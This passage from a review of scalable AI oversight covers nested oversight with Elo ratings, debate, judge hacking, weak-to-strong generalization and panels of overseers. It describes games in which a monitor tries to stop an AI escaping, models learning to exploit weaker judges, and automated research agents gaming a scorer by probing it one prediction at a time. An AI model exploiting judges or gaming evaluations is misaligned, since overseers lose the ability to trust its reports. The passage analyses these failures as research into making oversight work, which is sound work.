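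Kenton and colleagues matched their debaters by using one model for both roles. One copy solved maths problems and the other criticized the solutions. In early runs the critic still won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long criticisms, and the researchers had to limit its criticisms to 150 words or fewer. The copies had the same general capability, but they weren't evenly matched at this game. The "weaker" judge also started out slightly better than the debaters at the maths problems, and they overtook it only during training.

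### Separate ratings for overseers and agents

Engels and colleagues offer a mathematical model of nested oversight. They had 14 language models play four games that imitate oversight. In Mafia, a group looks for a hidden opponent. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for deliberate flaws in programs, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story. Each model played as both overseer and agent and received a separate Elo rating for each role in each game. The Elo formula predicts the overseer's chance of winning from the difference between its rating and the agent's. It predicts that an overseer will win half the time when the ratings are equal and 76% of the time when it has a 200-point lead.

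Engels and colleagues then linked these ratings to general capability, g, for which they used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, the voting leaderboard now called Arena. For each game and role, they modelled skill as a straight line with a flat stretch at each end:

- E(g) = E₁ when g ≤ g₁
- E(g) = E₁ + m(g − g₁) when g₁ < g < g₂
- E(g) = E₂ when g ≥ g₂

Below g₁, a model is too weak to play the game properly. Between g₁ and g₂, each point of general capability adds m points of skill at the game. Above g₂, extra capability makes no difference, much as two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. The researchers found all three stretches in a simple counting game they used as a trial. For other games, they left out the flat stretch at either end if the data didn't support it.

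The slope m varied widely between games and between roles. The table's last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the agent is 400 points more capable than the first overseer and the developer uses the best number of steps.

| Game | Skill as overseer | Skill as agent | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat | 51.7% |
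| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Roughly flat | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other three games at least partly because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the others.

By this point, Engels and colleagues are no longer using a single scale, because they give each model eight ratings besides its general one. If all eight rose exactly in step with general capability, the models could still be ranked in a single order. But that order wouldn't determine which model wins, because the result depends on one model's skill as an overseer and the other's as an agent.

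The results give some support to the premise that skill at overseeing rises with general capability. Overseers' ratings rose in all four games, though only slightly in Backdoor Code, but they stayed mostly flat when the researchers repeated Debate with a set of yes-or-no questions. Overseeing also involves several skills. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) compares AI judges under eight conditions. On one set of hard cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, 89.7%, but another judge was better at noticing what an answer left out. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro are close in general capability but differed sharply at catching overstated claims.

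It is reasonable to assume that one scale measures the gaps within a single game, because a given Elo lead means the same odds of winning anywhere on the scale. But a lead on Arena measures only how often voters prefer one model's answers to another's. The fitted straight line assumes that a 100-point Arena lead corresponds to the same difference in skill at finding planted flaws, whether the two models are weak or strong.

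Arena ratings have other weaknesses as a basis for these estimates. Engels and colleagues suggest that voters' tastes may explain why some of the weaker models didn't fit the curve in the counting game. The models ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 points, so the widest gap was 274 points, and every estimate for a 400-point gap extends the fitted lines past the data. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest agents won only about half their games against the weakest overseers, so the 10% success rate for oversight is far below anything the researchers observed. People don't have Arena ratings, so the model of oversight can't include a human as the first overseer.

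### When the gap decides the result

The model also shows when success depends only on the gap. Suppose the overseer has general capability g and the agent has g + d, and both are on the sloping part of their lines. Let A be the overseer's advantage in the game when both have g = 0, and let m₁ and m₂ be the slopes for overseers and agents. The overseer's lead is then

A + m₁g − m₂(g + d) = A + (m₁ − m₂)g − m₂d

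If the slopes are equal, the overseer's win rate depends on the gap d but not on g. If they differ, the same gap can be safe between weak models and dangerous between strong ones. With A = 400, an overseer slope of 0.5, an agent slope of 1 and a gap of 200, the overseer wins 76% of the time at g = 0, 50% at g = 400 and 24% at g = 800. If the agent's slope is zero, as it roughly was in Debate and Wargames, only the overseer's own level matters.

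Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested the premise directly by training two small language models to win an AI judge's approval for their answers to school maths problems. The judges accepted more wrong answers as training went on. Wang measured each judge's lead by comparing its skill at telling right answers from wrong ones with the trained model's accuracy. If only the lead mattered, a judge with a larger lead should have taken at least as long to fool. But a judge with a lead of 2.40 was fooled 3.5 times sooner than another judge with a lead of 1.49 over a different model. In a second comparison, between leads of 1.76 and 0.99, the judge with the larger lead was again fooled sooner.

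Across 12 combinations of judge and model, training fooled judges less if they were better at checking answers (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation with the gap was weaker and could easily be zero (−0.30). Judges of about the same size from three companies or institutes gave very different results, so size can't stand in for skill at checking. But 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally, and only one judge was smaller than the model it judged. Wang's results therefore count against the gap as a general rule, but say little about overseers much weaker than their agents.

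Kenton and colleagues trained a model against a judge that it overtook. When they made the judge weaker still, the model learned to exploit it faster. This fits the premise, but it would also happen if only the judge's skill mattered, because weakening the judge both lowers its skill and widens the gap between judge and model. An extra round of debate made up for the weaker judge, so how the debate is set up matters as well as which systems take part.

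*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares five pairs of models. In each pair, a weaker model judges a stronger one's solutions to programming problems or abstract puzzles. The paper measures how much better the judge does when a second copy of the stronger model can criticize the solution than when the judge hears only a defence of it. The judge is scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

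| Judge and stronger model | Problems each solves alone | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B | 65% and 74% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B | 59% and 68% | 1.4 (may be chance) |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-35B | 52% and 65% | −0.2 (may be chance) |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% and 63% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 29% and 61% | 15.7 |

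The first two pairs have almost the same gap in problem-solving, but the critic helped only one of the judges. In the three pairs where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarizing it. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs can't establish a law. Their experiment also measures the benefit of a critic rather than the overall success of oversight.

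The premise is most defensible if "gap" means the difference between the overseer's skill at checking a particular kind of work and the agent's skill at getting bad work past it. An Elo rating for each role is designed to measure this difference. But developers would have to measure both skills for every kind of work, and a general ranking would be little help. Some methods don't rely on gaps at all. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes one that combines several overseers, each judging a different aspect of an action, and becomes more cautious after every observed failure.

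### Splitting a 400-point gap

Even if all five premises hold, they don't guarantee that small enough steps will let us extend trust to stronger models. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the agent is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. The game also gives overseers a 400-point advantage, so an overseer beats an equally capable agent 91% of the time. In a single step, the agent's extra capability cancels this advantage, and oversight succeeds half the time.

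If the developer divides the gap into n equal steps, the overseer leads by 400 − 400/n points at each one. Engels and colleagues require every step to succeed and treat the steps as independent, so the probabilities from the Elo formula multiply:

P(all n steps succeed) = 1 / (1 + 10^(1/n − 1))ⁿ

| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
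| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 267 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 300 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 360 | 89% | 31% |

Two steps work best, because each further step makes the others easier but adds another chance to fail. However small the steps are, the overseer fails at least 9% of the time at each one, because it loses that often to an agent exactly as capable as itself. A chain with enough steps will almost certainly fail.

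Without a built-in advantage, splitting the gap into two steps lowers the success rate from 9% to 6%. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best in this case.

Nested oversight works much better when the game strongly favours the overseer. If both the advantage and the gap are 1,200 points, one step succeeds half the time, but seven steps succeed 98% of the time. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend designing oversight so that overseers start with an advantage and gain more from extra capability than agents do. With equal slopes and an advantage of 1,200 points, a 400-point gap would be safe 99% of the time even in one step, but none of their four games comes close to that.

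The conclusion also needs a premise about how quickly failures become rarer as the steps shrink. Suppose a developer divides a gap D into n steps of size D/n, and the total chance of failure is small enough to roughly equal the sum of the chances at each step. If the chance of failure at each step is proportional to the step's size, say cD/n, the total is about cD, so adding steps doesn't help. If it is proportional to the square of the step's size, the total is about cD²/n, which approaches zero as n grows. But if some chance of failure ε remains even between equals, as it always does in the Elo formula, the total is at least about nε, which grows with each added step.

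### Passing trust along the chain

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that an agent becomes a trustworthy overseer once it has passed a check. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps. In their games, an overseer succeeds by finding a flaw or picking the right debater, which doesn't make the agent it oversees more trustworthy. They also warn that real steps may depend on each other. Two steps that each succeed 76% of the time will both succeed 58% of the time if they are independent, 76% if they always succeed or fail together, and 52% if they never both fail.

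More hopefully, each generation may make the next one safer. If each step has a 10% chance of failing, a chain of ten steps has a 35% chance of success. If the chance of failure instead starts at 10% and halves at every step, the chain's chance of success stays above 81% however long it is. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* is the most detailed recent case for something like this. It argues that if the first AI systems people defer to are aligned, wise and competent enough, they will work to make their successors more so. Redwood Research is fairly confident that this self-correcting process is possible, but is not confident about how it would work or how hard it would be to start. The paper also mostly assumes that developers have already ruled out scheming by the first systems.

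Redwood Research asks for specific abilities, not just general capability. These include handling messy conceptual problems, anticipating safety issues and making good strategic decisions with little feedback. If the first systems lack one of these abilities, people could do that part of the work for a while. Redwood Research also expects that some of the necessary abilities could fall behind as general capability rises, so each generation would have to work on them deliberately. Otherwise a new model could be better than its overseer at most tasks but worse at overseeing the next model.

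## Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels when each knows what the other does not

In nested oversight, each overseer has to tell good work from bad. Burns and colleagues studied an arrangement that demands less of the overseer. A weak model, the teacher, labels examples as well as it can, and a strong model, the student, trains on those labels. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also copy its mistakes. The hope is that the student instead learns the intended task and does it better than the teacher.

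### How much of the gap the student recovers

To create the teacher, the researchers train a small model on correct answers to a task. The teacher then labels new examples, and a large model trains on them. The researchers also train another copy of the large model on correct answers, and its score serves as the student's ceiling. Burns and colleagues summarize the result as the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as a formula:

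PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. A student that scores the same as its teacher has a PGR of 0%.

The models in the study came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. The researchers then changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even where these contradicted the teacher's labels. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

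Results on other tasks were worse. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the teacher was close to them in size, but almost nothing when the teacher was one of the smallest. Training through a series of intermediate models improved the chess results. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students recovered only about 10% of the gap. This result is the most worrying because developers use such predictions to shape how their models behave.

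Burns and colleagues attribute the successes to elicitation. A large model has already learned a great deal in pretraining, its original training, so the labels only have to draw out what it knows rather than teach it the task. The ceiling is therefore meant to represent "everything the strong model knows".

### A student that scores 125%

The formula treats the ceiling as the best possible result. This is correct only if the teacher has nothing to add, meaning that the large model, once trained on correct answers, gets every question right that the teacher does. Suppose instead that the results on 100 questions look like this:

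| | Ceiling model right | Ceiling model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 50 | 10 |
| Teacher wrong | 30 | 10 |

The teacher gets 60 questions right and the ceiling model gets 80. Both get the same 50 right, so together they cover 60 + 80 − 50, or 90. A student that combined their knowledge well might reach 85, and its PGR would be (85 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 125%. With the joint ceiling of 90 in place of 80, its PGR would be (85 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 83%.

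A PGR below 100% can also hide what the teacher contributed. A student that answers 70 questions correctly has a PGR of 50%, whichever questions it gets right. It might get the 50 shared questions and 20 of the 30 that only the ceiling model knows, in which case it has learned nothing from the teacher that the ceiling model lacks. Or it might get the 50 shared questions, all ten that only the teacher knows, and ten of the 30 that only the ceiling model knows.

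The joint ceiling is too high, though. To reach 90, the student would have to pick the correct answer on all 40 questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. The joint count also includes lucky guesses. If two models answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, at least one of them would be right 75% of the time.

### Similar mistakes and smaller gains

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a strong model gains more from training on a weaker model's labels when the two make different mistakes. The test requires a measure of similarity that doesn't simply reflect accuracy, since two very accurate models will agree on most questions.

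They started from an older measure of similarity, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often independent models of the same accuracies would be. In the example, the teacher and the ceiling model are both right or both wrong on 60 of the 100 questions. Two independent models would be both right on 48 and both wrong on 8, for a total of 56. The actual total is 4 higher, out of a possible 44, so the similarity is 4 / 44, or 0.09. If the ceiling model had correctly answered all 60 questions that the teacher got right, with its own accuracy unchanged, the total would be 80 and the similarity would be 24 / 44, or 0.55.

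Their own measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), makes the same correction for chance but uses the probability each model gives to each possible answer. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. A CAPA of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models would, and higher values mean their mistakes are more alike.

Goel and colleagues paired four small models with three larger ones and, in each pair, trained the larger model on the smaller one's labels for 15 of Burns and colleagues' language tasks. The more similar the teacher and student were before training, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy, because when a teacher is far more accurate than the untrained student, the two give different answers and the student has a lot to learn. After the researchers controlled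 for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explained about an eighth of the remaining variation in students' gains.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Large model before training on the task | 75.1% |
| Small teacher | 79.2% |
| Large model trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Large model trained on correct answers | 86.3% |
| Joint ceiling (teacher or previous model right) | 89.2% |

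On these averages, the PGR is 46% with the usual ceiling and 33% with the joint one. In these experiments, "weak" and "strong" describe only the models' sizes. The weak teacher was more accurate than the strong student at the start, because the teacher had already trained on the task.

To find out where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues looked at questions that either the teacher or the model trained on correct answers got right, but not both. The student was right 71.9% of the time when only the model trained on correct answers was right, and 42.2% of the time when only the teacher was. They conclude that elicitation matters most, but that students also learn things from the teacher that they wouldn't have learned from correct answers.

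The 42.2% probably overstates how much the teacher helped. The questions have only two possible answers, and two copies of a model trained on different examples will differ on some of them by chance, so a student could get some of these questions right without the teacher's help. A fairer test would be to train a second copy on correct answers and see how often it got the same questions right.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on hard multiple-choice questions, then compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, as measured by CAPA, which corrects for accuracy. If this continues, models will have less to learn from each other's labels and will more often miss the same errors when checking each other's work.

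AI judges also tend to favour models similar to themselves. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges in the study showed this tendency, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. These results are correlations. The researchers also measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, so the pattern may not hold for longer work.

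### A teacher with a skill the student lacks

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) gives a mathematical account of a weaker teacher that knows something its student does not. The paper's example is a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which requires both logical reasoning and knowledge of vocabulary and grammar. Reasoning is hard to learn but useful for many tasks, while vocabulary and grammar are easier to learn but of little use elsewhere. A small teacher trained on the language may know the vocabulary but lack the reasoning skill, while a large student can reason but doesn't know the words, so neither model is better at both.

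In their model, the input x is a long list of numbers and each skill is a direction in the space of inputs. The correct answer, apart from noise, is

y = f(x·βₑ) + g(x·βₕ)

where βₑ is the direction of the easy skill and βₕ that of the hard one. A network learns a skill by aligning its weights with the direction. The easy direction is one along which the answer has an overall upward or downward trend, as with f(z) = z, so even a straight-line fit would detect it. With g(z) = z² − 1, by contrast, large positive and large negative values give the same answer, and a straight-line fit finds nothing.

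The teacher starts with random weights and takes one training step on correct answers, which aligns it with the easy direction but not the hard one. The student starts already aligned with the hard direction, as if from pretraining, and takes one step on the teacher's labels. Moniri and Hassani prove that the student is then aligned with both directions. The theorem describes a limit in which the number of examples, the length of the inputs and the width of the networks grow in proportion. It also requires that the step sizes stay bounded and that the student's initial alignment isn't too strong.

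The theorem guarantees only that both alignments are above zero. It doesn't establish how large they are, or that the student makes fewer errors than the teacher. A student trained on correct answers could presumably learn the easy skill too, so this kind of teaching needn't produce a PGR above 100%. PGR can exceed 100% only if the teacher knows something that the student wouldn't learn even from correct answers, like the answers to the ten questions in the example.

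Moniri and Hassani also warn that too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget the hard skill, since a teacher without that skill can't demonstrate it. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a study of linear regression, finds that what the teacher's features can't represent limits how well the student can perform. To match the teacher, the student discards information it could have used.

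Burns and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice. When the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the examples. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that the student's error can differ from the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training on the teacher's labels reduces this disagreement, so a student that trains too long can no longer do better than the teacher.

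### Mistakes that average out

A student can also benefit from differing from its teacher without learning anything that the teacher knows better. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of recognizing a car's brand from a photograph. The teacher looks at the car's shape and the student looks at the logo. The teacher learned from a small set of partly wrong labels, so it makes mistakes that depend on details of the car's shape. These mistakes are random noise to a student that looks only at logos, and they average out over many photographs. A student that also looked at the shape would learn the mistakes as if they were part of the task.

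The mathematics makes this precise. Let the teacher rely on d_w independent features and the student on d_s, with an overlap of d_o between them, and let the teacher label N new examples. If both sets of features are good enough for the task, noise in the teacher's training data causes nearly all the error, and

student's error / teacher's error ≈ (d_o + (d_s / N)(d_w − d_o)) / d_w

The student keeps all the error in the overlapping features. It keeps only a fraction d_s / N of the rest, which disappears as the number of labels grows. The PGR, calculated from errors, is at least 1 minus this ratio. Dong and colleagues ran simulations with 200 features for the teacher, 100 for the student and three different overlaps. If the teacher labels 2,000 examples, the formula gives these values:

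| Overlap | Share of the teacher's error that the student keeps | PGR is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 50 | 29% | 71% |
| 90 | 48% | 52% |

In the simulations with an overlap of 90, the student still beat its teacher. But the same large model did better when it trained directly on the few noisy labels the teacher had used, so the teacher didn't help. When the labels had little noise, the student sometimes failed to beat the teacher. The theory therefore applies to teachers that had poor training data, not to teachers that lack the ability to do the task.

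Dong and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues' correlation fits their own theory, but it fits Moniri and Hassani's equally well. A dissimilar teacher may help because it has more to add or because its mistakes are easier to ignore, and a single measure of similarity can't distinguish these explanations. The difference matters to an overseer because, if gains come only from ignoring mistakes, a teacher can't give the student any skill that the student couldn't have learned better from correct answers.

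Neither explanation requires a student that is stronger overall. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) prove that a student can outperform its teacher even when both are linear models of the same kind, trained by the same rule. This happens when the number of labels is within a certain range, because the student learns too little from too few labels and learns the teacher's noise from too many.

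Some theories place teacher and student on one scale. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) defines strength as the width of the network, which leaves out teachers that know something the student doesn't. In this model, the student's error shrinks, at best, as the square of the teacher's.

### The best teacher depends on the student

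If students copy only some of their teachers' mistakes, the most accurate teacher may not be the best one. Suppose teacher X has a squared error of 10. The student can reproduce 1 unit of that error, but its features can't express the other 9. Teacher Y has a squared error of only 4, but the student can reproduce all of it. The student should learn from X, because it would inherit an error of 1 from X and 4 from Y. A student with enough features to reproduce all of both teachers' errors should learn from Y.

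Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that this can happen whenever the student is a linear model and the measure is squared error. In one of their examples, the teachers' average error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. They also show that even unlimited unlabelled data isn't always enough to tell which teacher is better for a given student. Some correct labels can be enough, but people won't have those for tasks they can't do or check themselves.

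The best choice also depends on what the student is for. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) used small language models to help pretrain larger ones. The larger models generally got better at predicting unfamiliar kinds of text and at other tasks. But the largest, with 8 billion parameters, got worse at predicting text like its training data, whichever smaller teacher it had.

### What a student needs in order to be elicited

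Burns and colleagues assume much less about the teacher, and they have evidence for their explanation. Their largest models often did about as well with five correct examples in a prompt as after full training on the task, which suggests they already had most of the necessary knowledge. Larger students also copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, although the training rewarded copying.

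Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse how elicitation could work. In their theory, the student has learned roughly where a skill lies but not its exact direction. In their simulation, inputs have 1,024 dimensions, and the student has learned which 128 matter for the task. A small teacher that specializes in the task has nearly found the right direction within those 128. The student trains on the teacher's outputs, using inputs that come almost entirely from those dimensions.

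They prove that many of the student's neurons (its basic computing units) then align with the right direction. The number of steps this takes depends on the 128 dimensions, not on all 1,024. The student also keeps its other skills if those skills have enough neurons. In the simulation, alignment with the taught skill reached about 0.95 out of 1, and alignment with another skill stayed near 1. When the student instead trained on correct answers with inputs from the whole space, neurons for the other skill drifted towards the taught one.

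The theory doesn't explain everything Burns and colleagues found. In their experiments, students beat their teachers at the task they were taught. In the theory, the teacher's errors limit how well the student can align with the target, so the student surpasses its teacher by also having other skills. The proof also covers only the first layer of the network, so it doesn't establish how well the student would perform.

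Elicitation and complementary knowledge also overlap. Even in Awano and Suzuki's theory, the student doesn't know which of the many directions it could use is the right one, and the teacher supplies that knowledge. A model that has read millions of restaurant reviews may recognize comments on food, service and price without knowing which of these a set of labels measures. A teacher's labels can show it which one, even if they are often wrong. The disagreement is about how much else the teacher contributes.

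Human teachers may be harder to learn from than small models. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will know a lot about how people answer questions, which could make human mistakes easy to copy. In Dong and colleagues' terms, the overlap would be large. Burns and colleagues also note that their students had seen many human-level answers in pretraining. Superhuman knowledge wouldn't appear in the pretraining text, so it might be harder to draw out.

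### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents found much better ways to train a student on a weak teacher's labels. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. Both are open-weight models from Alibaba. The main task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four methods from earlier work, and their best result was a PGR of 23%.

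Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem, each starting from a different vague suggestion. They ran their own experiments and shared findings and code. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, they reached 97%. The work cost about $18,000.

Anthropic then tried the agents' two best methods on tasks the agents hadn't used to develop them. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in checking maths answers and 47% in checking code, which was still twice the human result. The second method recovered 75% in maths but made results worse in code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the study, that this method relied heavily on the answers the student gave before training, which were much less accurate for code.

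Several of the agents' methods weigh the teacher's labels against the student's predictions. One of them estimates how reliable each label is from the teacher's confidence, the student's prediction, how much that prediction changes when the prompt changes, and whether teacher and student agree. If a label looks unreliable, the method uses the student's prediction instead. It then trains the student on the corrected labels and repeats the process. This method recovered 78% of the gap on the chat task.

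The method didn't work at a larger scale. When the researchers used it to train Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. (Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that had recovered 78%.) The model's own preferences were too weak a signal to correct the teacher's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for those preferences too simply, by having the model choose between A and B without reasoning first.

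These results favour elicitation. The agents' methods worked when the student already had good answers that the researchers could draw out, and failed when it didn't. But a high PGR doesn't show that the teacher contributed anything. On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it had the student choose that answer without using the teacher. Anthropic disqualified this and other tricks that it caught, but by the formula alone, it would have counted as a success in weak-to-strong training.

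The 97% may also be somewhat too high. Agents could submit their predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could try many random variations and keep the one that happened to score best. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The maths and code results are better evidence because the agents had developed the methods on chat data, although the researchers readjusted the settings for each task.

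Automated researchers also need a score they can try to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner have since used them to reduce ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and flattery. For work that nobody can check, there would be no correct answers to train the ceiling model on, and so no way to calculate a PGR.

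## What oversight can guarantee when systems are incomparable

Regulators of other dangerous technologies set numerical limits on failure. US policy on nuclear reactors, for example, calls for fewer than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of operation. Engels and colleagues want such limits for AI oversight. An overseer's average success rate can't provide such a limit, because the agent's faults might all be of the kind the overseer is worst at finding.

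### One gap for each kind of fault

Suppose an AI agent builds software for a company, and an overseer checks its work for coding errors, security flaws and legal errors, such as licence breaches. We can measure the overseer's lead over the agent separately for each kind of fault, rather than using one overall lead. The lead for faults of kind k, Lₖ, is the overseer's rating at finding them minus the agent's rating at getting them past a check. The Elo formula converts Lₖ into pₖ, the chance that the overseer catches such a fault.

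| Kind of fault | Overseer's lead | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Coding errors | 200 | 76% |
| Security flaws | 200 | 76% |
| Legal errors | −100 | 36% |

If the three kinds are equally common, the overseer catches 63% of all faults. A single-scale model would use the mean lead of 100 points to predict 64%, which is so close that a test on an even mix of faults would not reveal a problem. But if all the agent's faults are legal errors, the overseer catches only 36% of them.

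In general, if a share qₖ of the faults is of kind k, the overseer catches

q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + q₃p₃

of them. This can't be lower than the smallest pₖ, and it equals the smallest pₖ when all the faults are of that kind. Without knowing the mix of faults, nobody can guarantee more than 36%. The average can hide much larger weaknesses than this one. With leads of 400, 400 and −500 points, the mean lead is still 100 and the average catch rate is 62%, but the overseer catches only 5% of legal errors.

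Training can concentrate an agent's faults where its overseer is weakest, even if the agent never looks for that weakness. Suppose training discourages the faults that the overseer catches, so that each round's faults come in the same proportions as those missed in the round before. If the faults are evenly mixed at first, the overseer catches 63% in the first round, 53% in the second and 45% in the third, and the rate keeps falling towards 36%. By the third round, 78% of the faults are legal errors.

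The kind of fault an overseer is worst at catching matters even more when oversight has to succeed many times in a row. Engels and colleagues calculate that if each round fails with probability p, the chance of no failure drops to one half after ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p) rounds. A much better overseer might catch 99% of coding errors and security flaws and 90% of legal errors. Judging by its average of 96%, we would expect a failure to become more likely than not after about 17 faults, but if the faults are all legal errors, it takes only seven.

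These guarantees cover only the kinds of fault that someone has listed and tested. If an agent makes a kind of mistake nobody thought of, there is no measured lead to put into the formula.

### Small steps between close peers

In the earlier example of nested oversight, each of the two overseers had a 200-point lead, and the chain succeeded 58% of the time. If one of them is 100 points behind on legal errors, the chain succeeds against legal errors only 27% of the time (0.76 × 0.36).

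Adding steps shrinks the general gap at each step, but it may not shrink this kind of weakness. In that example, the overseers' advantage and the total gap were both 400 points. Suppose an overseer's lead on legal errors can be 300 points smaller than its general lead, however close neighbouring systems are overall.

| Steps | Success with no weak field | Legal errors, if one step is weak | Legal errors, if every step is weak |
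|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 58% | 27% | 13% |
| 4 | 52% | 31% | 6% |
| 10 | 31% | 20% | 0.5% |

Splitting the capability gap into more steps still helps, up to a point, if only one step is weak. But if every step is weak in the same field, such as law, a single step is best, because each added step is another chance to miss a legal error.

Small steps keep general gaps small, but systems that are close in general ability are the least likely to have a clear order. A developer could choose neighbours with similar strengths, such as successive versions of one model, so that no field has a large gap. But similar models tend to make similar mistakes, so the overseer may miss the same errors that the agent missed. Neighbours with different strengths are more likely to detect each other's errors, but one may be far behind the other in some field.

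### A panel in place of a ranking

If several overseers share the work, no single one has to be good at everything. Suppose the company adds a legal overseer whose strengths are the opposite of the original's (the software overseer). The legal overseer is 200 points ahead of the agent on legal errors and 100 points behind on the other two kinds.

| Kind of fault | Software overseer alone | Legal overseer alone | Better of the two checks | Both check, with independent errors |
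|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding errors | 76% | 36% | 76% | 85% |
| Security flaws | 76% | 36% | 76% | 85% |
| Legal errors | 36% | 76% | 76% | 85% |

Neither overseer dominates the other, and neither is ahead of the agent on everything. The panel needs only one member in each field with a large enough lead:

for every kind of fault k, the largest Lₖ on the panel ≥ the required lead

Sending each case to one overseer works only if the company can tell which kind of fault to look for. The catch rate falls from 76% to 68% if one case in five goes to the wrong overseer, and to 56% if the company assigns cases at random. An agent could also try to hide a legal error by making the case look like a routine coding problem.

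If both overseers check everything, the company doesn't have to sort cases. The 85% catch rate assumes that their errors are independent. However much their errors overlap, the rate is still at least 76% if either overseer can block the work, because the two together catch at least as much as the better one does alone. Using both takes twice as much checking and produces more false alarms. If each overseer wrongly objects to 5% of sound work, the company will have to deal with objections to between 5% and 10% of it.

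Independence among overseers matters far more when none of them is good at finding a particular kind of fault. Five overseers that each catch 36% of legal errors would together catch 89% if their misses were independent, but only 36% if they all missed the same errors.

A panel also can't cover a field in which the agent outperforms every member. In the invented table of scores, Model C beats Model A at finding security flaws, and the human expert beats Model A at reviewing contracts. But Model A scores 90 at writing code, and the better of the other two scores only 60. They might still be able to oversee its code, since checking code may be easier than writing it. Either way, the company would need some form of weak-to-strong oversight for code, even if ordinary review were enough for everything else.

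### Experts who can only rule answers out

Human experts are an obvious choice for a panel, since each knows one field well, but a hard question may cross several fields, so that no single expert can answer it. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, ask experts only to rule out wrong answers. For example, a heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't heart disease.

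Their method applies to questions with K possible answers, each belonging to one expert's field. For every question, the researchers pick one of the K experts at random and ask whether the answer lies in that expert's field. A "yes" gives them the correct answer, while a "no" only rules out one option. They then estimate an AI system's accuracy, A, from the share q of its answers that avoid the ruled-out option:

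A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

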